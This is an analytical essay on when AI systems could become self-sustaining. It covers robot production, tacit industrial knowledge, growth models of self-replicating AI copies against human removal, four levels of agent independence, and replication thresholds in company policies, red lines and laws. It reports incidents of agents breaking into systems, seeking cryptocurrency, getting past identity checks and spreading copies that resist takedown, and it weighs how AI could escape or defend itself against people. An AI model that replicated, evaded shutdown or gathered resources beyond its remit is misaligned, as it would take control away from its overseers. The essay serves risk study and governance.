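Lee and Cotra disagree about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Lee thinks their bodies are far from good enough. A robot can dance, which is mostly a matter of physics, but it struggles to pick up a fragile object without crushing it, because its hands have much less sensitivity and control than a person's. Cotra thinks the robots' control software is the bigger problem, as it was for self-driving cars.

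*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, provides some of the best evidence for Cotra's view. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded using a split hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such simple tools, a sufficiently capable AI system probably could too. Lee partly agrees, and says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

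But Lee's other objection is reliability, and Binder's examples don't answer it, because people repaired those machines when they broke. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee argues that a robot isn't economically viable if a motor in its elbow grinds down after a week and it has to go back to the factory.

Tesla's experience in 2026 gives some support to both. The company raised production of its Optimus humanoid from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August, as Lambert reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). It uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories do specific, pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas.

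In October, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk postponed deliveries of the Optimus robot to outside customers until around the end of 2027. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), Musk said Tesla first had to fix the AI, the electromechanical design, and reliability, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. The hand is the main hardware problem because its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear.

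Durability matters because the number of robots at work eventually equals the number built each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. Tesla designed its new production line to make a million robots a year. At that rate, the line could maintain a workforce of about 83,000 if each robot lasted a month, or 10 million if each lasted ten years.

### What robots do in factories

Other companies' humanoids also do narrow jobs. BMW has tested one that moves parts from containers to trolleys at its South Carolina plant, and a BMW manager admits it is slower than a person, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calls humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

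The Chinese company Aitu makes robots that handle fabric for sewing machines. In June 2026 its chief executive put their efficiency at 20–30% of a human worker's, and a reporter for 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) watched one take ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to a table. By July the company was reporting a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Aitu's general manager said that humanoids do individual steps well but can't run an entire production process without people.

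Xinhua also describes a more impressive trial, in which a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in eight hours at an electronics factory, or about one task every 13 seconds. But a single error-free shift is compatible with a true error rate of about one in 760, which would mean roughly nine errors a day if the robot worked around the clock. These would hardly matter with a technician nearby, but in a factory without people, another robot would have to correct every one of them, including those that jammed the line or damaged the first robot.

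### How quickly production could grow

Cotra asked Lee to imagine that everyone agreed robot bodies were good enough and that production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that extrapolating would then make sense, as people do for solar panels, but doesn't think today's robots are good enough for the trend to have started. Once there is a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

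Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Counts for 2026 differ. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports a little over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, whereas Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report that puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimate for all of 2025.

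Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that Lee had been too pessimistic. But this rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing rather than productive work. Lee also wanted to see lower costs and easier repairs, and Musk's comments suggest that robots still need to become much more durable.

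Denain and Rivière also examined what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million.

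If output reached 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, manufacturers would have made 100 million humanoids by about the end of 2035, just within Cotra's ten years. So the production figures don't rule out the forecast, but they leave very little room for delay. By about the end of 2027, somebody would have to build a robot that can do most manual work, and the robots would have to last for years.

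### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even a large workforce of excellent robots would have to know how to run a chip plant. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. 潮新闻 points out that experienced workers in chemical plants, too, can tell from a machine's vibration or noise that something is wrong, and engineers don't yet know how to pass all of this on to robots.

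Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI systems on this tacit knowledge before people disappeared, because automating the work would be profitable. AI systems might also become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first reply depends on how much money chip makers would save. Lee expects that they have already automated most routine tasks and employ people largely to fix machines, so replacing the staff wouldn't make a plant dramatically faster. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. If a shortage of trained workers slows the construction of new plants, robots that could do those workers' jobs would be very valuable.

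Automated carriers already move wafers between machines in modern chip plants, and data-centre operators already manage most servers remotely. The people who remain mostly install, maintain and repair equipment. That work is varied and requires dexterity, so it is among the hardest for today's robots. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record what people and robots do at each stage, which would show how far automation has gone.

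Trial and error could recover lost chipmaking knowledge, but slowly. A wafer typically spends two or three months in an advanced plant, so a mistake that shows up only in the finished chip takes that long to discover. Twenty successive rounds of correction would take three to five years. At a 10% annual failure rate, about 60% of the existing processors would still work after five years. Lost knowledge might therefore delay rather than stop AI systems that already had power and capable robots, unless they had to relearn too many other industries at the same time.

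### The number of people still needed

Cotra would like researchers to track how many people AI systems need as that number falls from perhaps tens of millions today. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Cheap specialised machines would do most of the work, and people would carry parts to them, unload self-driving trucks and fix what breaks. This would make people far more productive, but it could leave AI systems dependent on them for a long time.

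Many of these people would have to be on site, even at a mine that needs a person for only 1% of its work. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees. If the AI supply chain had 100,000 such sites, an assumed figure, it would need about 500,000 people, even if they spent nearly all of each shift waiting.

Binder thinks the last few tasks matter much less. If people still have to do one task in 20, the workers whom robots replace elsewhere can move to that task, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. By then, Binder expects, AI systems will probably have worked out how to do the remaining tasks. This is a good argument about economic growth while people are alive, but it doesn't apply to Cotra's test, because an industry that needs people for one essential task in 20 stops when they die.

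Cotra's answer to the same problem is general-purpose robots. Companies automated a few intellectual tasks, such as arithmetic and chess, separately, and then language models learned many others at about the same time. If physical work follows the same pattern, a robot that can repair most machines in a chip plant may also be able to help at a mine. Lee watches humanoids for this reason, and would take fast progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will keep an essential role.

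### Microscopic and biological machines

AI systems might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks AI far more intelligent than people could direct laboratory research from a data centre and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would avoid the problems humanoid robots have with motors, reducers and worn fingers.

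A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, a research note posted to the forum LessWrong, suggests an intermediate version in which engineered creatures would multiply as quickly as fruit flies, then merge into large "biorobots" that build ordinary factories. Fruit fly populations can double their mass every one to three days, and metamorphosis turns one kind of body into another.

Nobody has designed an organism remotely like this. Doing so would probably require a far better understanding of biology than anyone has, and AI systems with that understanding might have easier options. Lee doesn't rule out the biological route, but thinks it could take decades. Lee compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but they still can't build a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one.

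Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on this biological route. The disagreement is about how much intelligence can speed up experiments. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is estimating how long AI systems with specified abilities and resources would take to develop particular physical technologies. Until somebody does, forecasts of self-sufficiency through biology will depend mostly on intuition.

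### How fast a robot workforce could double

Once robots can do every job in making robots, their number can grow without more human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in two ways how fast that number could grow.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about 48% of the value of their buildings and equipment. If they had turned all of that added value into more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their capital in about two years. Forethought expects better management by AI systems to shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

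The second estimate is of how soon a robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a humanoid works three times as many hours and does twice as much per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months. Including the time needed to build more factories raises the estimate to between one and two years, and including cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year.

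That second estimate depends heavily on how productive the robot is. If it worked around the clock at 25% of human speed, roughly the speed of Aitu's robots during a shift, it would do $30,000 worth of work a year and take more than three years to pay for itself. Robots that wore out sooner would not earn enough to replace themselves.

Binder used more detailed data, the US government's record of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if robots replaced the workers and all output were reinvested. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If only half of output were reinvested, doubling would take 20 months.

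Both estimates assume that the difficult part, developing AI that can do all the work people do, is already done. They are evidence that physical production could grow extremely fast after full automation, but not that full automation is near. Forethought notes that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

### A higher ceiling

AI systems that steal, rent or buy computers are limited to the hardware that people make. A physically self-sufficient population of AI systems would not have that limit. If it started with the equivalent of a million H100 processors and doubled its hardware every year, it would have the equivalent of about a billion after ten years.

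AI systems couldn't start a self-sustaining chip industry with a few stolen servers, because the industry would need mines, chemical plants and power stations before it could make a single modern chip. These facilities would also be impossible to hide. A large chip plant can use as much electricity as a small city, and surviving people could see it, cut its power lines or bomb it. AI systems would therefore need either people's permission to build the industry or the ability to defend it.

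Growth would also take time at first. Binder modelled companies starting from today's economy with AI that could do all human work. In the model, electricity generation would take about four years to double, because power stations need so much capital, and two more years to double again. Cheap oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the later doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

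Energy ultimately limits how many robots could run on Earth. Sunlight reaches the planet at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Forethought calculates that 5% of it could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about the power a human body uses. That is more than 10,000 robots for every person now alive. Starting from 100,000 robots, a population would need 30 doublings to reach 10¹⁴, or 30 years at one doubling a year.

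## Whether the transition is sudden or gradual, and where rules draw a line

A robot workforce that doubled once a year would give people years of warning. Software copies might double in days, so people would have far less time to notice that an AI system had become self-sustaining. There may be no definite moment when this happens, which has made it hard for companies and governments to write rules about it.

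### The case for a sharp change

The main argument for a sharp change comes from the growth model, in which a small improvement in the AI model can determine whether a population of copies spreads or dies out. Suppose people remove 20% of the copies each day. If each copy makes new ones at a rate of 19% a day, a population of 1,000 will shrink to about 26 in a year. If a slightly better AI model raises that rate to 21%, the population will grow to about 38,000, provided the copies can find enough hardware.

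The release of an open-weight model also happens on a definite day, and the developer can't reverse it. The model might become able to replicate after its release, because users keep improving the scaffolding around it, so it could pass a safety test on the day of its release and fail the same test six months later. Anthropic (2023) allowed for such improvements in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy counted as part of a model's abilities whatever it could do after extra training, better tools or better prompts that cost less than 1% of the original training.

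Ability can also improve in jumps. In Palisade's experiment, the success rate of Claude models rose from 16% to 81% between two releases three months apart. The Fudan team found in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that only models scoring above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, replicated. The team gave each model only ten attempts, so some lower-scoring models may also have had the ability. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Success seemed to rise more gradually with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion.

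### The case for a gradual one

The growth model uses one rate of copying and one rate of removal, but these rates differ between types of machine. The same worm might spread on neglected television boxes, barely survive on office computers and die out in data centres. As AI models improved, they would probably become able to spread on one type of machine after another, and each type would give them only part of the world's hardware.

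Self-funding, self-hosting and physical self-sufficiency are also likely to arrive at different times, with physical self-sufficiency perhaps decades after the other two.

Growth is also slow near the threshold. If copies multiply at 21% a day and people remove 20%, the population takes 69 days to double. The shift from decline to growth is not dramatic, but after it people have to act, because they can no longer wait for the copies to die out.

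Even a population that doubled every three days would take 40 days to grow from 100 copies to a million. How much of that time people can use depends on how quickly they respond. Such a population would grow by about 5% in the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to start shutting down its agents in July 2026, and fivefold in the week that the players in RAND's exercises needed to identify the attacker. It could fill all the hardware it could reach in the seven months that passed before Anthropic found its January incident.

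Defenders could also push the population back below the threshold. In the example with 21% growth, removing 22% of the copies a day instead of 20% would be enough, but they would have to keep this up.

The change from decline to growth is sharp for one model on one type of machine. The wider transition to self-sustaining AI looks gradual because it consists of many such changes spread over years. The most likely exception is the release of an open-weight model so much better than earlier ones that it can spread on several types of machine at once.

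### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the path to what they call a self-sovereign agent. The first three columns of the table follow their scheme, and the last shows roughly where current systems fall.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it | Closest current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and compute | End the process or revoke its passwords | Almost all agents |
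| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and covers its costs | Shut down its server, however much money it has | Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents, in part |
| 3. Replicating | Sets up copies elsewhere and passes on its keys and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones appear | Palisade's Qwen agents, in the laboratory |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its tactics, tools and code when conditions change | The same, against copies that adapt to each takedown | None |

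The levels measure an agent's independence, not its ability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were much more capable than Truth Terminal, but they were at level 1 because OpenAI supplied their computers and could end their runs.

Level 2 is close but unproven. Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents hold their own wallets, but nobody has published accounts showing that such an agent covered all its costs, including human help, for a long period.

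Palisade's agents copied themselves and passed on their instructions, but only to machines the researchers had prepared, and nobody was trying to remove them. That falls short of level 3, which requires copies to appear faster than people remove them. The closest to level 4 is probably the small model in Anthropic's experiment that got better at installation by reading notes from earlier copies. This is a very narrow kind of adaptation, and Qu and colleagues consider reliable self-modification an unsolved problem.

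Agents needn't reach the levels in order. A worm that steals its computing power could replicate without ever earning money, and so skip level 2. Even an agent at level 4, the highest level, would still depend on power stations to run. It might not have aims of its own. Qu and colleagues assume that it keeps pursuing a goal its developer chose, such as steady revenue, after the developer can no longer stop it.

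Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make such agents less common by refusing to host them, though they cannot stop them from existing. This is probably right, but for harm such as fraud, keeping the number of copies at 100 instead of 100,000 would prevent most of the damage.

### Workers who might be replaceable

The later threshold, at which AI systems need no people at all, could be even harder to locate. During the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, nobody would know for certain whether AI systems could manage without the few people still working for them.

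A company could test whether a power station can run without people by sending its workers home for a month, but the result would be weak evidence about whether it could do so indefinitely. If a fault that only a person could fix occurred once every five years on average, a one-month trial would have about a 98% chance of missing it. A test of the whole supply chain would have to include every mine, chemical plant and repair firm at once, and no government is likely to allow that.

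Cotra suggests that AI systems without enough robots to maintain the power grid might also manage without people by improvising a solution. A list of the jobs people still do would therefore not show whether those people were essential. Cotra doesn't think anyone should wait for a clear answer before introducing measures to align and control AI systems.

### Warning signs

People could watch for each capacity separately, though some of the most important facts would probably become clear only later.

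| Capacity | What people could observe beforehand | What might become clear only later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-funding | Agents whose income exceeds all their costs, including human help | Whether they stay profitable once customers and platforms react |
| Self-hosting | Models copying themselves across well-defended test networks, or sudden waves of automated server rentals | Whether copies spread faster than people remove them, and whether any survive a takedown |
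| Physical self-sufficiency | Power stations and factories that run for months without staff | Whether the last workers are replaceable |

Cotra suggests that developers could also look for attempts to obtain money, servers or control of equipment, because an AI system that was trying to take over would probably try to become more self-sufficient first. The incidents of 2026 show that looking for these would produce some false alarms. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and got past identity checks because it was trying to finish a hacking test.

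Even if responders found a population of copies, they might not know whether it was growing. If their estimates could be off by 50% in either direction, they could overestimate the population at first and underestimate it later, so it could triple while appearing not to change. At a growth rate of 1% a day, tripling takes about 110 days.

Companies have already had trouble telling whether their models have passed simpler thresholds. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

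The same month, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Replication is easier to test in one way, because a copy either responds or it doesn't. But laboratory tests can't measure how fast hosts and police around the world would remove the copies, and that rate is half of the persistence condition.

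### Anthropic's replication threshold

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It divided replication into three stages:

- **ASL-3:** the model shows early signs of being able to replicate in a laboratory, with nobody trying to stop it.
- **ASL-4, as a first guess:** the model can replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, but a focused human effort can still stop it.
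- **Possibly higher:** the model can survive in the long term against concerted human resistance.

These stages resemble the gradual account, but the policy imposed new requirements once a model reached the first one. A model at ASL-3 needed much stronger security against theft, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready.

The ASL-3 test used tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. With Anthropic's five example tasks, three successes in 50 attempts could be enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic deliberately set it this low to get a warning before models became dangerous. One task was to build a simple worm that spread to almost undefended machines and kept working after the evaluator shut down the machine it started from. GLM-5.2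 completed a quite similar exercise in Anthropic's 2026 experiment.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3 safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered didn't justify ASL-3 protections. The October 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research.

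Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the checkpoint as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. One concern behind it was systems that earn their own revenue and use it to run copies in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations", which closely matches self-sustaining AI except that it doesn't involve robots. The longest time horizon METR has reported for public models is now 27 hours, well past the eight-hour upper limit.

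The rewritten policy of February 2026 has no replication threshold or checkpoint, and neither does the July version. The nearest category covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic's general reasons for the rewrite were the ambiguity of thresholds, slow government action, and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. It gave no specific reason for dropping the checkpoint in its announcement or changelog.

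Critics objected at each stage. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, pointed out that the original test was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the 2024 revision, complained that the new policy mentioned autonomous replication only in a parenthesis and left out models stealing their own weights. The old policy had covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from escaping, whereas the new one covered only security against theft. The Centre for the Governance of AI was more sympathetic to the 2026 rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it preferred honesty about constraints to commitments a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

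The earlier revision probably made little difference to Anthropic's security in practice, because the company activated ASL-3 safeguards anyway in May 2025, mainly to guard against chemical and biological weapons. The larger loss is that no particular replication test result now requires Anthropic to act. That doesn't justify keeping a badly calibrated threshold, but a better threshold could have specified how well defended the targets must be.

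### OpenAI's research category

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing a model if its risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The Fudan team reports that the framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk under model autonomy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split model autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became a "tracked" category, with thresholds that can delay a release or halt development. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies without such thresholds. OpenAI said the threat models for these two weren't yet mature enough. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

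Replication seems to fit the last of these criteria better than most risks do, because nobody can recall the copies. It fits the severity criterion less well. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A population of copies that stole $100 million a year would take 2,000 years to steal $200 billion.

OpenAI's definition of the category is also narrow, because it covers only replication that causes severe harm without using a capability from a tracked category. An agent that spreads by breaking into computers uses hacking skills, so OpenAI would deal with it mainly under cybersecurity. The replication category would then mostly cover agents that rent their servers or persuade people to help them. This division is reasonable if the cybersecurity safeguards work, but it makes it easy to overlook a model that is moderately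 good at everything replication requires.

Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised the change for its stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication. Air and colleagues see the change as a downgrade because replication no longer blocks a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given additional training). This matters for replication because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

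The framework may change again. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind also dropped its replication threshold. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed this level and added a section on models that might reason well enough to undermine human control.

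### International red lines

Scientists were asking governments to forbid AI replication while companies were removing it from their thresholds. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a short list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

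The word "able" makes this line very strict, because the line then forbids the ability as well as the act. The Fudan team would probably say that several open-weight models had crossed it by March 2025, while its critics would say that copying files on a machine with full permissions doesn't count. If the Fudan team is right, nobody can undo this, because people have already downloaded the models. A ban on the act would be easier to enforce against companies, but it would apply only after somebody had tried it.

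The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, is an appeal to governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it. The call doesn't prescribe a list of limits, but its organisers give autonomous self-replication as an example. Governments would still have to decide what counts as replication, and the disagreement over the Fudan studies suggests this wouldn't be easy.

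### Laws and codes

Laws mostly deal with loss of control in general. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report a loss of control that causes death or injury, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. If runaway copies of a model only stole money, the developer wouldn't have to report it under this rule.

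The European Union's AI Act is more explicit. Its introductory recitals list models making copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, treats loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. It also asks them to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, including theft by the model itself. A population of AI copies that doubled every three days would roughly triple in five days and grow 32-fold in 15, so deadlines of five and 15 days are slow for an emergency, although companies can report sooner.

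These rules have started to affect companies' own documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet such obligations. It has risk tiers for loss of control, even though replication is still only a research category in the company's main framework.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize control from humans. But the framework is guidance and doesn't set a pass-or-fail test for developers.

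All of these rules bind a developer or another identifiable company, and an agent at level 3 or 4 might not have one. Qu and colleagues therefore suggest regulating the agent's surroundings, for example by having cloud companies look for unusual patterns of automated server rental and check for a human before sensitive transactions. They also consider giving such agents a limited legal identity, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance. This could protect the people who release the agents from liability, so Qu and colleagues would keep those people liable and allow the agent's funds to be seized. Seizure might work for stablecoins, but not for bitcoin held by an agent that won't hand over its key.
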